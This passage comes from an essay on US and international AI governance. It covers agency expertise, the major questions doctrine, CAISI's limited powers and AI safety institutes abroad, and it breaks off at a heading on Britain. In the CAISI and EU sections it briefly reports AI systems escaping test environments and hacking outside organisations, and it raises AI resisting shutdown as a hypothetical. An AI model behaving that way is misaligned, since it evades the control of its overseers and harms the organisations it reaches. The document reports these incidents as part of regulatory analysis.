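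Those 38 agencies averaged 47.9, against 56.9 for the rest. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan allowed for each agency's funding and political leaning, and it stayed the same when he compared agencies within the same department. That gap is fairly large, but these factors together explained only about 11% of the variation in scores. The ratings also came from the George W. Bush administration, which scored conservative agencies higher. The difference in political leaning between the Labor and Interior departments corresponded to about 11 points, slightly more than the gap for combining duties.

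Carrigan found that agencies with mixed duties did about equally badly at regulating (49.0) and at their other work (48.2). This fits poorly with Biber's theory, because if agencies neglect one job for another, their scores for the two should differ. Biber could reply that the ratings measured progress on stated goals, and that agencies neglect the goals that nobody knows how to measure.

Carrigan also found that about 29% of staff in these agencies strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to the agency's priorities, against 32% elsewhere. His later article, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018), found that agencies with more programmes performed worse, mainly because they were more likely to have to support and restrain the same people or companies. The CFTC has come close to this with prediction markets, since it has gone to court against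 the states over the exchanges' contracts while writing the rules that restrain the exchanges.

This evidence doesn't show that giving an agency a new duty makes it perform worse, because Congress may give mixed duties to agencies that were already struggling or whose work is harder. Carrigan also studied regulators that have work other than regulation, whereas the CFTC's problem is that it must regulate two kinds of harm.

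The evidence also doesn't settle whether to split agencies with competing missions. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the Interior Department broke up the Minerals Management Service, which had regulated offshore drilling while also promoting it and collecting the revenue. Carrigan thinks splitting an agency can backfire, because people doing related work in separate agencies may fail to coordinate. He also argues that politicians and the public help set an agency's priorities, so a reorganisation may not change them.

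### Keeping the people who learned

An agency's knowledge is mostly in the heads of its staff, so it can lose expertise when they leave. This happened to the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) after Congress merged it into the Department of Homeland Security. Many of the executives who had managed the response to the September 11 attacks left, some of them discouraged by the merger or by political interference. When Hurricane Katrina approached the Gulf Coast, 15% to 20% of FEMA's jobs were vacant. Bertelli and Lewis (2012), in *Policy Influence, Agency-Specific Expertise, and Exit in the Federal Service*, say that the departures made it harder to apply the lessons of earlier disasters and broke up working relationships with state emergency managers.

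In a 2007–08 survey of federal executives, the largest of its kind at the time, Bertelli and Lewis found that executives were more likely to say they intended to leave if senior civil servants in their agency had little influence over policy. This supports Gailmard and Patty's view that officials see influence over policy as one of the rewards of the job, although the survey measured intentions rather than departures.

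Executives with more knowledge specific to their agency were less likely to plan on leaving, but where private employers were keen to hire, this effect disappeared and may even have reversed. One explanation is that people who master their agency's own systems also tend to have skills that companies want. Cameron, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2016) use a formal model to find that an agency needs quite different pay and promotion rules to build expertise if that expertise is valuable in the private sector. Bolton and McCrain, in *A foot out the door*, count the policy expertise that officials gain in federal jobs among the things that draw them into lobbying. This is a problem for regulators of new products. A CFTC lawyer who learns crypto law becomes more attractive to crypto companies, whereas knowledge of potato futures probably never made much difference to most people's earnings.

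Politics affects whether staff build expertise as well as whether they leave. Richardson's survey of federal executives, published in the Journal of Politics, found that those who saw their agency as politicised were more likely to leave and less likely to do things that build expertise. In *What research tells us about politicization and state capacity*, Moynihan argues that people whose superiors can easily remove them have little reason to improve skills that their employer doesn't value. He also cites research finding that the Post Office performed better after it adopted civil service rules because fewer staff left, especially in election years.

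The learning condition leaves all this out because it treats the agency as one person who will still be there to use what they learn. It needs another term, q, for the chance that an official will still be in post. In the middle row of the table, p × w × V came to 30 and the agency learned. If its staff put q at only 60%, the figure falls to 18, below the cost of 20, and they don't learn.

Staff cuts since 2025 at the CFTC, NHTSA and the FDA's tobacco centre have given federal employees good reason to lower their estimates of q. Even employees the tobacco centre brought back may now hesitate to spend years acquiring knowledge that only the FDA can use.

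## Do courts count missing expertise against an agency's claim to authority?

In four rulings since 2006, the US Supreme Court has treated an agency's or official's lack of expertise as a sign that Congress never gave them the power in dispute. The justices reason that Congress wouldn't knowingly leave a decision to people who know little about the subject, so an agency that reads an unclear statute that way has probably misread it. The later rulings draw on the FDA's 2000 tobacco case, although the FDA's scientists knew plenty about nicotine and the agency lost on other grounds.

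### A lawyer judging medicine

In 1994 Oregon voters approved a law that lets doctors prescribe a lethal dose of medicine to terminally ill patients who ask for one. The federal Controlled Substances Act, which Congress passed in 1970 to fight drug abuse and trafficking, also covers these drugs. To prescribe them, a doctor needs a registration from the Attorney General, who heads the Justice Department and can withdraw the registration if it is "inconsistent with the public interest". In 2001 Attorney General John Ashcroft declared that helping a patient die was not a "legitimate medical purpose", so doctors who used the Oregon law would be breaking the federal one. His predecessor, Janet Reno, had concluded that the Act did not give her the power to do this.

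Six Supreme Court justices rejected Ashcroft's rule in *Gonzales v. Oregon* (2006). Justice Anthony Kennedy noted that Congress had put the Attorney General in charge of registering doctors and pursuing illegal dealing, but had left medical judgments to the health secretary. To bring a new drug under the Act, for instance, the Attorney General must accept the secretary's medical findings, and he can't go ahead if the secretary disagrees. Kennedy concluded that Congress had not wanted to leave medical judgments to "an executive official who lacks medical expertise". He gave Ashcroft's reading little weight partly for that reason and partly because Ashcroft had apparently consulted nobody outside the Justice Department.

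The inference is persuasive here because, in the same Act, Congress had named the official with the expertise. If any federal official had the power to decide what counts as medicine, it was the Secretary of Health and Human Services, not Attorney General Ashcroft.

### Health insurance and the tax service

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created health insurance marketplaces called exchanges and offered tax credits to people on low and middle incomes who bought a plan through "an Exchange established by the State". Thirty-four states left the federal government to set up their exchanges, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, decided that buyers in those states could have the credits too. If the IRS was wrong, five or six million people stood to lose the credits, according to Justia's summary of the case that followed, *King v. Burwell* (2015).

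Judges would normally have asked only whether the Act's wording was unclear and whether the IRS had read it reasonably. In the Supreme Court's *King v. Burwell* (2015), Chief Justice John Roberts did not give the IRS that deference. The tax credits cost billions of dollars a year, and he thought Congress was very unlikely to have left the question to tax officials with "no expertise in crafting health insurance policy". He interpreted the Act himself and, joined by five other justices, reached the same answer as the IRS.

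The Court denied the IRS deference because the agency lacked expertise, but it still upheld the rule. Because the Court interpreted the Act's words itself, a later administration can't reinterpret them unless Congress amends the Act.

A post on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, described major implications for the many other social programmes that Congress has put in the tax code for the IRS to run. Those programmes are also evidence against Roberts's inference. Congress regularly gives social policy to the IRS, presumably because the agency already has people's incomes on file.

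### Pandemic rules and power stations

In 2021 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) banned many evictions in counties where COVID-19 was spreading quickly. It relied on a 1944 law that lets it make the rules it judges necessary to stop disease crossing state lines, and that lists measures such as fumigation and pest extermination. The CDC reasoned that some evicted tenants would move to another state and take the virus with them.

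In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), the Supreme Court majority found this link far too indirect. The ban covered between 6 and 17 million tenants at risk of eviction, and relations between landlords and tenants are mainly a matter for the states. The majority asked whether a law that stretched that far would also let the CDC order free grocery deliveries for the sick. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented, noting that health officials had stopped evictions during an influenza epidemic in 1920 and that the same law allows quarantines, which restrict people more.

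The majority said nothing about the CDC's expertise, and had little reason to question it, because the agency knew as much as anyone in government about how the disease spread. The CDC also had authority over the harm, but it lost because its remedy, an eviction moratorium, belonged to housing law.

The Supreme Court returned to the question of expertise five months later, in *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates dangers at work, had told employers with more than 100 staff to require either vaccination or masks and weekly tests. The rule covered about 84 million people. According to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Supreme Court Report*, the Court blocked it by six votes to three, saying that OSHA's "sphere of expertise" was hazards at work and not public health in general. The three dissenters thought that a virus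 spreading through workplaces was the kind of "new hazard" the statute mentions, and they accused the Court itself of acting "outside of its competence".

The point about expertise adds little to the majority's case. OSHA's field is workplace hazards because its statute covers them, and the two sides were arguing about whether COVID-19 was one.

The last case concerned the EPA, which limits pollution from power stations according to the "best system of emission reduction". Until 2015 it had always based these limits on ways to run a plant more cleanly. That year, its Clean Power Plan counted a shift from coal to gas, wind and solar power as the best system, which would have cut coal's share of American electricity from 38% to 27% by 2030. The plan never took effect. In 2022 the Court ruled 6–3 in *West Virginia v. EPA* that the agency had no power to adopt it.

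The government had tried to reassure the justices that the EPA would not endanger the electricity grid. Roberts took this as a sign of how much authority the agency was claiming, because it would be weighing national energy policy by itself. The next point in the ruling's official summary, reprinted by FindLaw, is that the EPA had admitted that electricity transmission, distribution and storage were outside its traditional expertise. The agency had modelled how much power gas and renewables could supply at reasonable cost, so it was not guessing, but its admission still counted against it.

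This discourages agencies from admitting gaps in their expertise. An agency that wants money to hire specialists has to tell Congress that it lacks them, and an opponent can later cite that statement in court. A brief against Kalshi has already cited the CFTC's 2024 remark that it was not a gaming regulator.

### How sure must the judges be?

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court set out what it now calls the major questions doctrine. The doctrine applies when an agency claims a power of great economic and political significance and there is reason to doubt that Congress meant to grant it. The agency must then show "clear congressional authorization" rather than just a plausible reading of the statute.

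Gorod, Frazelle and Rowell (2023) list five signs that judges have taken as reasons for doubt:

- The agency has never used the power before.
- The power doesn't fit the rest of the statute.
- The agency relies on a vague or minor provision.
- The subject lies outside the agency's expertise.
- Congress has acted as if the agency lacked the power, for example by rejecting a bill to grant it.

*The Major Questions Doctrine*, an article in the California Law Review, explains that judges first used the doctrine only to withhold deference from agencies and later turned it into a presumption against them. The IRS faced the earlier version in 2015, so it could lose deference and still win.

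Courts deferred to agencies on ordinary questions until 2024. Under a 1984 ruling known as *Chevron*, judges accepted any reasonable reading of an unclear statute by the agency that administered it, on the theory that Congress had left the gap for the agency to fill. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can still find an agency's reasoning persuasive, and they still respect its choices where Congress has plainly given it discretion. PolicyRisk, a reference site, lists the ruling among several that have moved power from agencies to Congress and the courts.

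The table shows how the changes combine. The percentages stand for how likely a judge thinks it is that a statute covers a new product. Judges don't write such numbers down, so these are invented.

| Judge's view that the statute covers the product | Ordinary question before 2024 | Ordinary question now | Major question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Agency wins | Agency loses | Agency loses |
| 60% | Agency wins | Agency wins | Agency loses |
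| 95% | Agency wins | Agency wins | Agency wins |

New technology tends to fall in the first two rows. Legislators who wrote "commodity" or "device" into a statute decades ago had no view about products that didn't exist yet, so those words seldom settle whether an agency has authority over them. At least one of the five signs is also almost always present, since no agency has a history of regulating a newly invented product.

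### Is missing expertise good evidence?

How much missing expertise should count against an agency's claim depends on how often Congress gives power to agencies that lack expertise. Suppose that Congress meant to grant the power in 100 of 200 disputed claims, and that the agency lacks expertise in 30 of those 100 and in 60 of the others. The agency is then right in 30 of the 90 cases where expertise is missing, or a third, compared with half of all the claims. Missing expertise should therefore make a judge more doubtful of the agency's claim, but it doesn't settle the case.

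Now suppose the same statute names another official who has the expertise, as in the Oregon case. Congress would hardly ever pass over that official on purpose, so the 30 might fall to 5. The agency would then be right in 5 cases out of 65, or about 8%. Missing expertise is strong evidence against the agency's claim when the statute names someone better qualified, but fairly weak evidence otherwise.

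The earlier cases suggest that the first number is not small. Congress gave swaps to a futures regulator in 2010 and cigarettes to a drug regulator in 2009. A legislator may know that an agency is a poor fit and still prefer it to having no regulator, especially if the alternative is building a new agency. Defenders of the doctrine can fairly reply that Congress used plain words both times, which is all the Court requires. But this shows only that Congress can be clear about products it already knows.

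Kennedy's opinion in the Oregon case also contains a better test than the one the Court has since applied. He quoted an earlier ruling that Congress presumably gives the power to interpret a statute to whoever is in the best position to *develop* familiarity and expertise. On that view, whether an agency could learn matters more than what it knows when it goes to court, and the FDA's tobacco centre shows that agencies sometimes can learn.

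The EPA had faced the opposite problem in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), after refusing under President George W. Bush a petition to find that carbon dioxide from cars contributed to harmful climate change. It argued that greenhouse gases were not air pollutants and gave policy reasons for not acting, such as that a global problem needed a comprehensive national or international approach. As the Federalist Society's *Courthouse Steps Decision Webinar* recounts, the Court ruled 5–4 that the agency had read the definition of air pollutant too narrowly and that its other reasons were policy arguments better left to Congress. The agency could not use those reasons to avoid answering the scientific question.

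The EPA thus had to address greenhouse gases after a 2007 ruling, and a 2022 ruling barred it from using its most ambitious tool against them. The rulings are legally consistent, since the first concerned what the Clean Air Act covers and the second concerned how the agency may regulate those gases. But they left the EPA responsible for a harm it could reduce only in limited ways.

Defenders have a good example of an agency stretching a statute. In 2014 the EPA argued that "air pollutant" also included greenhouse gases in a part of the Act that requires permits. Its reading was plausible, but as the Supreme Court later recalled, it would have required permits for millions of small sources, such as hotels and office buildings, that had never needed one. Congress had written that part with other pollution in mind, so it worked badly for a gas that nearly every boiler emits.

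They also argue that stretching lets Congress avoid hard choices. Members who don't want to vote on evictions or coal can leave the matter to an agency and then criticise the result. The CDC acted after Congress had let its own eviction ban lapse, and the EPA adopted a kind of programme that Congress had declined to enact. Capozzi (2025) defends the doctrine on related grounds, arguing that it reflects how ordinary readers expect a legislature to delegate important powers and that it protects the states and the balance between the branches of government.

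Congress has a mixed record of acting once a court leaves a decision to it. After the tobacco ruling, it wrote a much better standard than the old drug law could have supplied, but it took nine years. It has not replaced the Clean Power Plan with a similar mandate, and the Senate failed to advance a crypto bill as recently as September. Leske (2026) goes further than most critics, arguing that judges now use the doctrine to defeat agencies even where Congress has given those agencies the power to act.

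The justices disagree about how much the major questions doctrine should matter. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under a 1977 emergency law, which lets a president "regulate" imports but never mentions tariffs. Six justices agreed that the law didn't authorise the tariffs, but only Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on the doctrine. Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. Roberts counted the tariffs' size and novelty against the president, along with Congress's control over taxes, but did not rely on a lack of expertise. Lack of expertise has been a supporting reason in these cases, and no agency has lost on that alone.

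### Applying an old statute to AI

The invented Toy Safety Bureau, which may act against toys that pose an unreasonable risk of physical injury, illustrates where an agency would stand if it tried to regulate AI. Suppose a company puts a chatbot in its talking bear, the bear tells a child to push a fork into a socket, and the bureau orders a recall. The bureau's engineers may know nothing about language models, but it has recalled dangerous toys since 1970, and a toy that leads children to electrocute themselves is dangerous. NHTSA was in much the same position with Toyota's software. It lacked software engineers, but that never cast doubt on its authority.

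Next, the bureau requires every toymaker to test its chatbots for dangerous advice before sale. The requirement is new, and under *Loper Bright* the bureau would have to persuade judges that its statute lets it require such testing. But the rule covers only toys and physical injury, so it probably doesn't raise a major question.

Then the bureau decides that the fault lies in the underlying model and orders AI developers to get its approval before releasing any model that a toymaker might use. Since a toymaker might use almost any model, the bureau would be licensing the whole AI industry. It would need a statute that clearly granted that power, because its knowledge of child injuries would not give it the authority, just as the CDC's knowledge of disease didn't give it authority over evictions.

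An agency therefore has a reasonable chance of using existing law against a particular harmful use of AI in its own field, and a poor chance of using it to control how companies develop AI in general. For cases in between, the Oregon ruling suggests an agency can improve its chances by consulting people who know the subject and publishing its reasoning, since judges give more weight to a view that is thorough and consistent over time. An agency that borrowed testers from CAISI would be in a stronger position in court than Ashcroft was, but their expertise could not give it legal authority it lacks.

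A president might try an emergency law instead. In the tariff case, Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett said the doctrine has no exception for emergency laws. Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, who dissented, would have made an exception for foreign affairs, so they might be more receptive to a measure about foreign access to American AI than to one about domestic use. Neither group is a majority, and the result would depend on the wording of the law.

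Congress could remove most of the difficulty by naming AI in a statute. Justice Gorsuch has linked the major questions doctrine to the older idea that Congress may not give away its lawmaking power, and that idea could threaten even a clear grant of authority if the grant is very broad. But in 2025 the Court upheld the Federal Communications Commission's broad authority to collect money from telecoms companies to subsidise phone and internet service.

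Agencies that decline to regulate AI face much less trouble in court. The doctrine limits agencies that claim power, and an agency that declines to act can cite it as a reason, as the EPA did in 2019 when it repealed its own Clean Power Plan. Someone who wants to force such an agency to act can rely on *Massachusetts v. EPA*, but only if the statute clearly covers the harm and the agency has refused a proper request. Campaigners for drone privacy rules spent six years in that process without getting a court to decide whether the FAA had to write any.

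## Who has authority over AI harms today, and who has the knowledge?

The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on AI. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which federal agencies use their existing powers and states supply many of the binding rules. Judges are wary of agencies that stretch old statutes, so an AI harm is likely to have a federal regulator only if it resembles something an agency already regulates.

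State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150 of them, according to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Curl and Rozenshtein think "AI legislation" is too vague a label to be useful, so they sort AI harms into six kinds: misinformation, biased automated decisions, loss of privacy, economic harm from automation, security threats and psychological harm. These kinds overlap. For example, a shop that uses AI to charge customers different prices may invade their privacy, overcharge them and discriminate by race.

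Curl and Rozenshtein don't claim their list of six is complete. It leaves out ordinary physical accidents, such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian or a program missing a tumour. Federal agencies are better equipped for such accidents than for most of the six.

| Harm | Who has legal power | Legal standard | Who has the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty medical AI | FDA | Reasonable assurance that a device is safe and effective | FDA reviewers, for products sold as medical devices |
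| Crashes of automated cars | NHTSA | No unreasonable risk to safety | Mostly the manufacturers, and a small NHTSA office |
| Bias in hiring | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) | No discrimination, including unjustified unequal effects | The EEOC on discrimination, software vendors on their models |
| Bias in lending | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, FTC and bank regulators | No discrimination, and reasons for each refusal | Bank examiners and the lenders |
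| Fraud and deception | FTC | No unfair or deceptive practices | The FTC on sales tactics, less so on models |
| AI in securities markets | SEC | No fraud or manipulation, and advisers must serve their clients | The SEC on trading, the firms on their software |
| Dangerous cyber or biological capabilities | No federal agency has general power over the models | None in federal law | AI developers, CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) |

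### Harms that resemble old ones

The FDA has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, most of them for reading medical images. Its reviewers ask how often a program misses a tumour and how often it reports one that isn't there, as they would for any diagnostic test. General chatbots are harder to assess. Someone with chest pain can ask one whether to go to hospital, and they may die if the answer is wrong, just as they might if a heart monitor were faulty.

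Whether the chatbot is a medical device depends on the use its maker intends, and the maker can say it sells a general assistant. The FDA could revive its 1996 argument about cigarettes, that a company's design choices show what it intends. A company that trains a chatbot to answer medical questions well presumably expects people to ask them. But the FDA would then have to review the safety and effectiveness of a product that also does many non-medical tasks and changes every few months.

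NHTSA can order a recall of a self-driving car just as it can for a car with bad brakes, but the 2025 cuts fell hardest on its office for automated vehicles.

The EEOC has enforced the law against discrimination at work since the 1960s. AI adds a complication, because a screening program can be equally accurate for men and women and still recommend women far less often. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 80 of the men but only 40 of the women are qualified, perhaps because fewer women had the chance to train. The program recommends 80 men and 40 women, and 90% of its recommendations in each group are right. It has therefore picked out 90% of the qualified people in each group, 72 men and 36 women. The program is equally accurate for both sexes by both measures, but it recommends women at half the rate of men. Under a rule of thumb in federal guidelines from 1978, a rate below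 four-fifths of the other group's is evidence of discrimination.

Curl and Rozenshtein cite a count of at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which can't hold at the same time, so hiring more statisticians would not tell the EEOC which one to use. Employment law gives a partial answer, because an employer whose test has unequal effects must show that the test is necessary for the job. But in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal effects rather than intent. Those cases matter most for screening programs, which have no intentions. The EEOC has the legal authority and decades of experience, but the federal government has chosen to use them less.

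Some states have tried to fill the gap, with uneven results. Illinois passed a law against discriminatory AI in hiring. Colorado's 2024 law would require developers of high-risk systems to use "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination, but the state postponed it until at least June 2026. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill.

The FTC has the widest reach of any agency in the table, because the ban on unfair or deceptive practices covers almost any business. A practice is unfair only if it causes substantial injury that customers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. That could cover a great deal of AI, but the FTC mostly acts after the harm has happened, and how far it goes depends on who is running it. In 2024 it barred the company Rytr from offering a tool that could write fake customer reviews, then set the order aside in December 2025, citing the administration's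 AI policy.

The SEC can punish an investment adviser who lies about using AI. But suppose hundreds of funds rely on the same few models, and the models all recommend selling the same shares at the same time. The price could collapse even though nobody lied or tried to manipulate it. The SEC understands crashes as well as anyone, but most of the law it enforces concerns dishonesty and conflicts of interest. In 2023 it proposed a rule on firms whose software steers customers towards whatever profits the firm, and it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

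Other harms don't fit any agency's authority, even poorly. The United States has no general federal privacy law, so when Clearview AI built a facial-recognition database from billions of images taken from websites, people in the images sued under state laws and reached a $50 million settlement. No agency has authority to stop an employer from replacing its staff with software. The psychological harm that companion chatbots can do to lonely or very young users falls between the jurisdictions of several agencies.

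### Dangerous capabilities

Existing agencies are least suited to handling security threats. A model's ability to break into computer networks or help somebody make a pathogen exists before anyone has used the model. Police can arrest a person who uses it to attack a hospital, but they can't do much about the ability itself.

In April 2026 Anthropic said that its new AI model, Mythos, was so good at finding weaknesses in software that a public release would be too dangerous. No agency was responsible for checking this claim or deciding what should happen next. According to Gold's CNN report *It feels like early COVID*, the Commerce Department turned to export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners. Officials thought that people could get around the model's safeguards, and the Department's ban forced Anthropic to withdraw both Mythos and its public version,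 Fable. In the same period, the White House pressed OpenAI to limit its strongest model to government-approved partners. Both companies objected. The disputes were eventually settled, and the models were widely released.

The ban shows that the government can find a legal tool when it is alarmed enough. But export law was written to keep sensitive goods from foreign rivals, not to test the safety of products sold at home. Anthropic complained that the decision was not grounded in technical facts. A statute with a safety standard would have required the government to publish its reasons and let the company contest them, as NHTSA had to do with Toyota's critics.

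California has come closest to writing such a statute. Its 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and imposes duties related to catastrophic risks and "critical safety incidents". The law mainly requires disclosure, so it does more to inform the public about a dangerous model than to let officials stop one.

### Knowledge without power

Most of the earlier cases involved an agency with authority over a product it did not understand. CAISI has the reverse problem. Its staff can test whether a model would help an amateur attack a power grid, but they can't make a company hand over the model. If the result is alarming, CAISI can't delay the release or fine anybody. *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page that CAISI's parent institute, NIST, updated in September 2026, lists the institute's work in this field as research, testing, guidelines,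 standards and best practices, but not enforcement.

CAISI also fits poorly with the condition proposed earlier, that officials who can't act on what they learn have little reason to learn it. Its staff did learn, because their whole job was testing and other people were supposed to act on the results. But such a body depends on someone in power wanting its findings.

Some of its knowledge would be hard to replace. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told CNN that hardly anyone outside government can measure whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. A company can't check its model's answers against secrets it isn't allowed to see.

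CAISI got access to AI models through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic had already signed when CAISI announced on 5 May 2026 that Google, Microsoft and xAI would also let it test models before release. It then had agreements with all the leading American developers. A few days later the notice disappeared from its website. By Gold's account, the White House had asked for the deletion because the announcement would conflict with an executive order the president was planning, and had also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and stay out of meetings between agencies.

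The order came in June and set up a voluntary programme for reviewing powerful models before release, but people in the companies said they were still unsure which models it covered. Several parts of the government had a claim on the work:

- The Office of the National Cyber Director, in the White House, coordinates policy on cybersecurity.
- The Commerce Department houses CAISI and had also imposed the export ban.
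- The Treasury and the Pentagon both take part in AI oversight.
- Some officials wanted the NSA, the government's electronic spying agency, to do the testing. Others replied that only CAISI had the right staff, and that the NSA's secrecy rules would get in the way.

Administration officials defend this arrangement by arguing that AI touches many industries. That is a fair reason for many agencies to regulate the uses of AI, but a weaker one for several to share the testing of a single model. A company that hears different things from each agency may deal with whichever is friendliest. Early in the year, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Anthropic kept working closely with the White House. A federal court has since ruled against the designation, although a related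 case was still pending when CNN reported the ruling.

CAISI was badly placed to win this contest. The director it hired in April was gone within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. CNN put CAISI's staff at roughly 30 and its annual funding at under $15 million.

OpenAI disclosed in July that a system had escaped from its test environment and hacked into another organisation, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar incidents. By then CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments of models, and in August members of Congress began asking why it had stopped. In September President Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, without explaining how the government would check on them.

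Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, describes a later plan to have three senior CAISI officials report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The same month, Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his "AI czar". CAISI also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses the president's preferred term for AI.

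In the latest account, an Associated Press article published by ABC News on 8 November 2026 (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*), two former officials said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre still had no permanent director, and the head of its parent institute was filling in. The article puts the centre's annual allocation at $10 million.

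Critics quoted there fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think the move may bring it more influence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. Testers who work for the president's advisers are more likely to be heard before a model comes out, which matters a lot for a body with no power of its own. But their findings then matter only if those advisers use them, and if nothing is published, neither Congress nor anyone else can tell what the advisers ignored. The move also gives nobody new legal power, since the export controls remain with the Commerce Department, where CAISI already was.

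### Twenty other jurisdictions

Other governments have mostly separated knowledge from authority in the same way. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the European Union and nineteen countries or territories, including France, Japan, Brazil, Kenya and Peru. None is home to a developer of the most advanced models, so the sample excludes the United States and China.

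Five researchers searched official sources between 8 June and 30 July 2026 for rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. They read the original texts, looking for four things: duties to assess large-scale risks, duties to test models, prohibitions with some means of detecting breaches, and duties to report serious incidents. If a complete search found nothing, they recorded that as a finding. Outside experts checked the results for every jurisdiction. The final set contains 382 relevant provisions from 101 laws, strategies and guidance documents.

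Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. The pattern is clearest for testing, where six of 136 provisions are binding and only two of those six oblige a model's maker to do anything, one in the EU and one in South Korea. The paper is not entirely consistent on this, as its abstract omits South Korea. In most of the 136, the party responsible for testing checks its own model or its own use of one.

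Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have an AI safety institute or a similar body. Only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The others, including those in Britain, Canada, Germany, India and Australia, can measure and advise. None of the eleven is named in the texts as responsible for watching for breaches of a prohibition.

More than half of the 127 prohibitions don't say how anyone would detect a breach. Most of the others either leave the regulated company to monitor itself or don't say who should monitor it. By the paper's percentages, only about eight name an independent monitor, always an older institution such as a police force, a court or a procurement ministry. Suppose a country bans AI systems that resist being switched off. Its police will investigate if somebody complains, but they can't test for the behaviour. The country's safety institute could do so quickly, but nobody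 has asked it to.

Schwab and colleagues also counted 144 public bodies with some role in governing AI. Nearly four in five existed before they took on AI, and most of those have since received a formal mandate for it. So regulators well beyond the United States commonly take on AI as an extra subject. Of the 31 bodies created specially for AI, four have or would have enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and one proposed in a Kenyan bill that has not passed.

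The study has real limits, most of which the researchers state themselves:

- It records what documents say and doesn't look at what officials do. A Japanese expert told them that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", so some soft rules are harder than they look.
- It records the powers a body has on paper, without its staff, budget or skill.
- It leaves out defence and national security, where some of the work on dangerous capabilities probably happens.
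- The researchers chose the twenty for variety, partly by the languages they could read, so the percentages don't describe the world.
- They built their categories partly from the EU's own law, which helps to explain why the EU scores best.

Most of this doesn't affect the finding about the eleven institutes, because it concerns what the legal texts assign. It shows that nobody has made it the institutes' job to notice breaches, though they may still notice some.

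A government may also have good reasons to keep testers away from enforcement, since companies will probably show more to a body that can't punish them. Of the twenty, only India has deliberately made this choice for incident reports. Its guidelines propose a national database to which companies could report without fear of a penalty, and a financial committee there has recommended tolerance towards firms that disclose problems in good faith. This works if another body can act on what the reports reveal, but most of the twenty have no such body for general-purpose models.

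### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, comes closest to combining legal power with expertise. It sorts AI systems by the risk of their use, and national authorities in each member state do most of the supervising. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces separate rules for general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk", and its provider must test it, assess the risks and report serious incidents. The AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model itself and impose fines. It has also brought in outside experts, including METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, under a contract on assessing the risk that people lose control of an AI. The AI Office arranged this help in advance, whereas NHTSA borrowed NASA's engineers only after years of complaints.

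South Korea, the other place with a binding threshold, sets it at 10²⁶ operations and adds two conditions. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is therefore presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU but falls outside the equivalent category in South Korea.

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out that the division between national authorities and the AI Office is less clear for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own with little supervision. Suppose an Italian travel company builds a booking agent on an American developer's model, and the agent misreads a customer's request and spends her savings on hotels. The Italian authorities supervise the agent because it is a system, while the AI Office supervises the underlying model. If the fault lies in how the two work together, each regulator has only part of the evidence. Gardhouse and colleagues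 also doubt that governments are paying for the technical expertise needed to supervise agents.

The Act's definition of a serious incident has a similar weakness. It covers an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious damage to property or the environment. This fits a hospital program that wrongly discharges a patient who then dies much better than it fits a general model. If a model breaks out of its test environment and reaches outside computers but is caught before it damages anything, the definition probably doesn't cover it, even though the people responsible for safety would badly want to know.

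The EU's voluntary code of practice for model providers mentions near misses, but the provider decides whether one is serious enough to matter. No binding rule in any of the twenty jurisdictions requires providers to report near misses. Providers of high-risk systems must report incidents within fixed periods, while providers of general models must report them "without undue delay", which is hard to enforce because no particular day counts as late.

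The EU has also postponed much of the Act. Most duties on high-risk systems, which include hiring and credit-scoring software, will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028. Schwab and colleagues discuss the writer Anton Leicht, who argues that enforcement against the big American developers is politically fragile because the United States resists foreign control of its AI industry. He may be right, since an agency with a sound legal standard, adequate tools and good advisers can still hesitate to fine a company whose government might retaliate.

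### Britain

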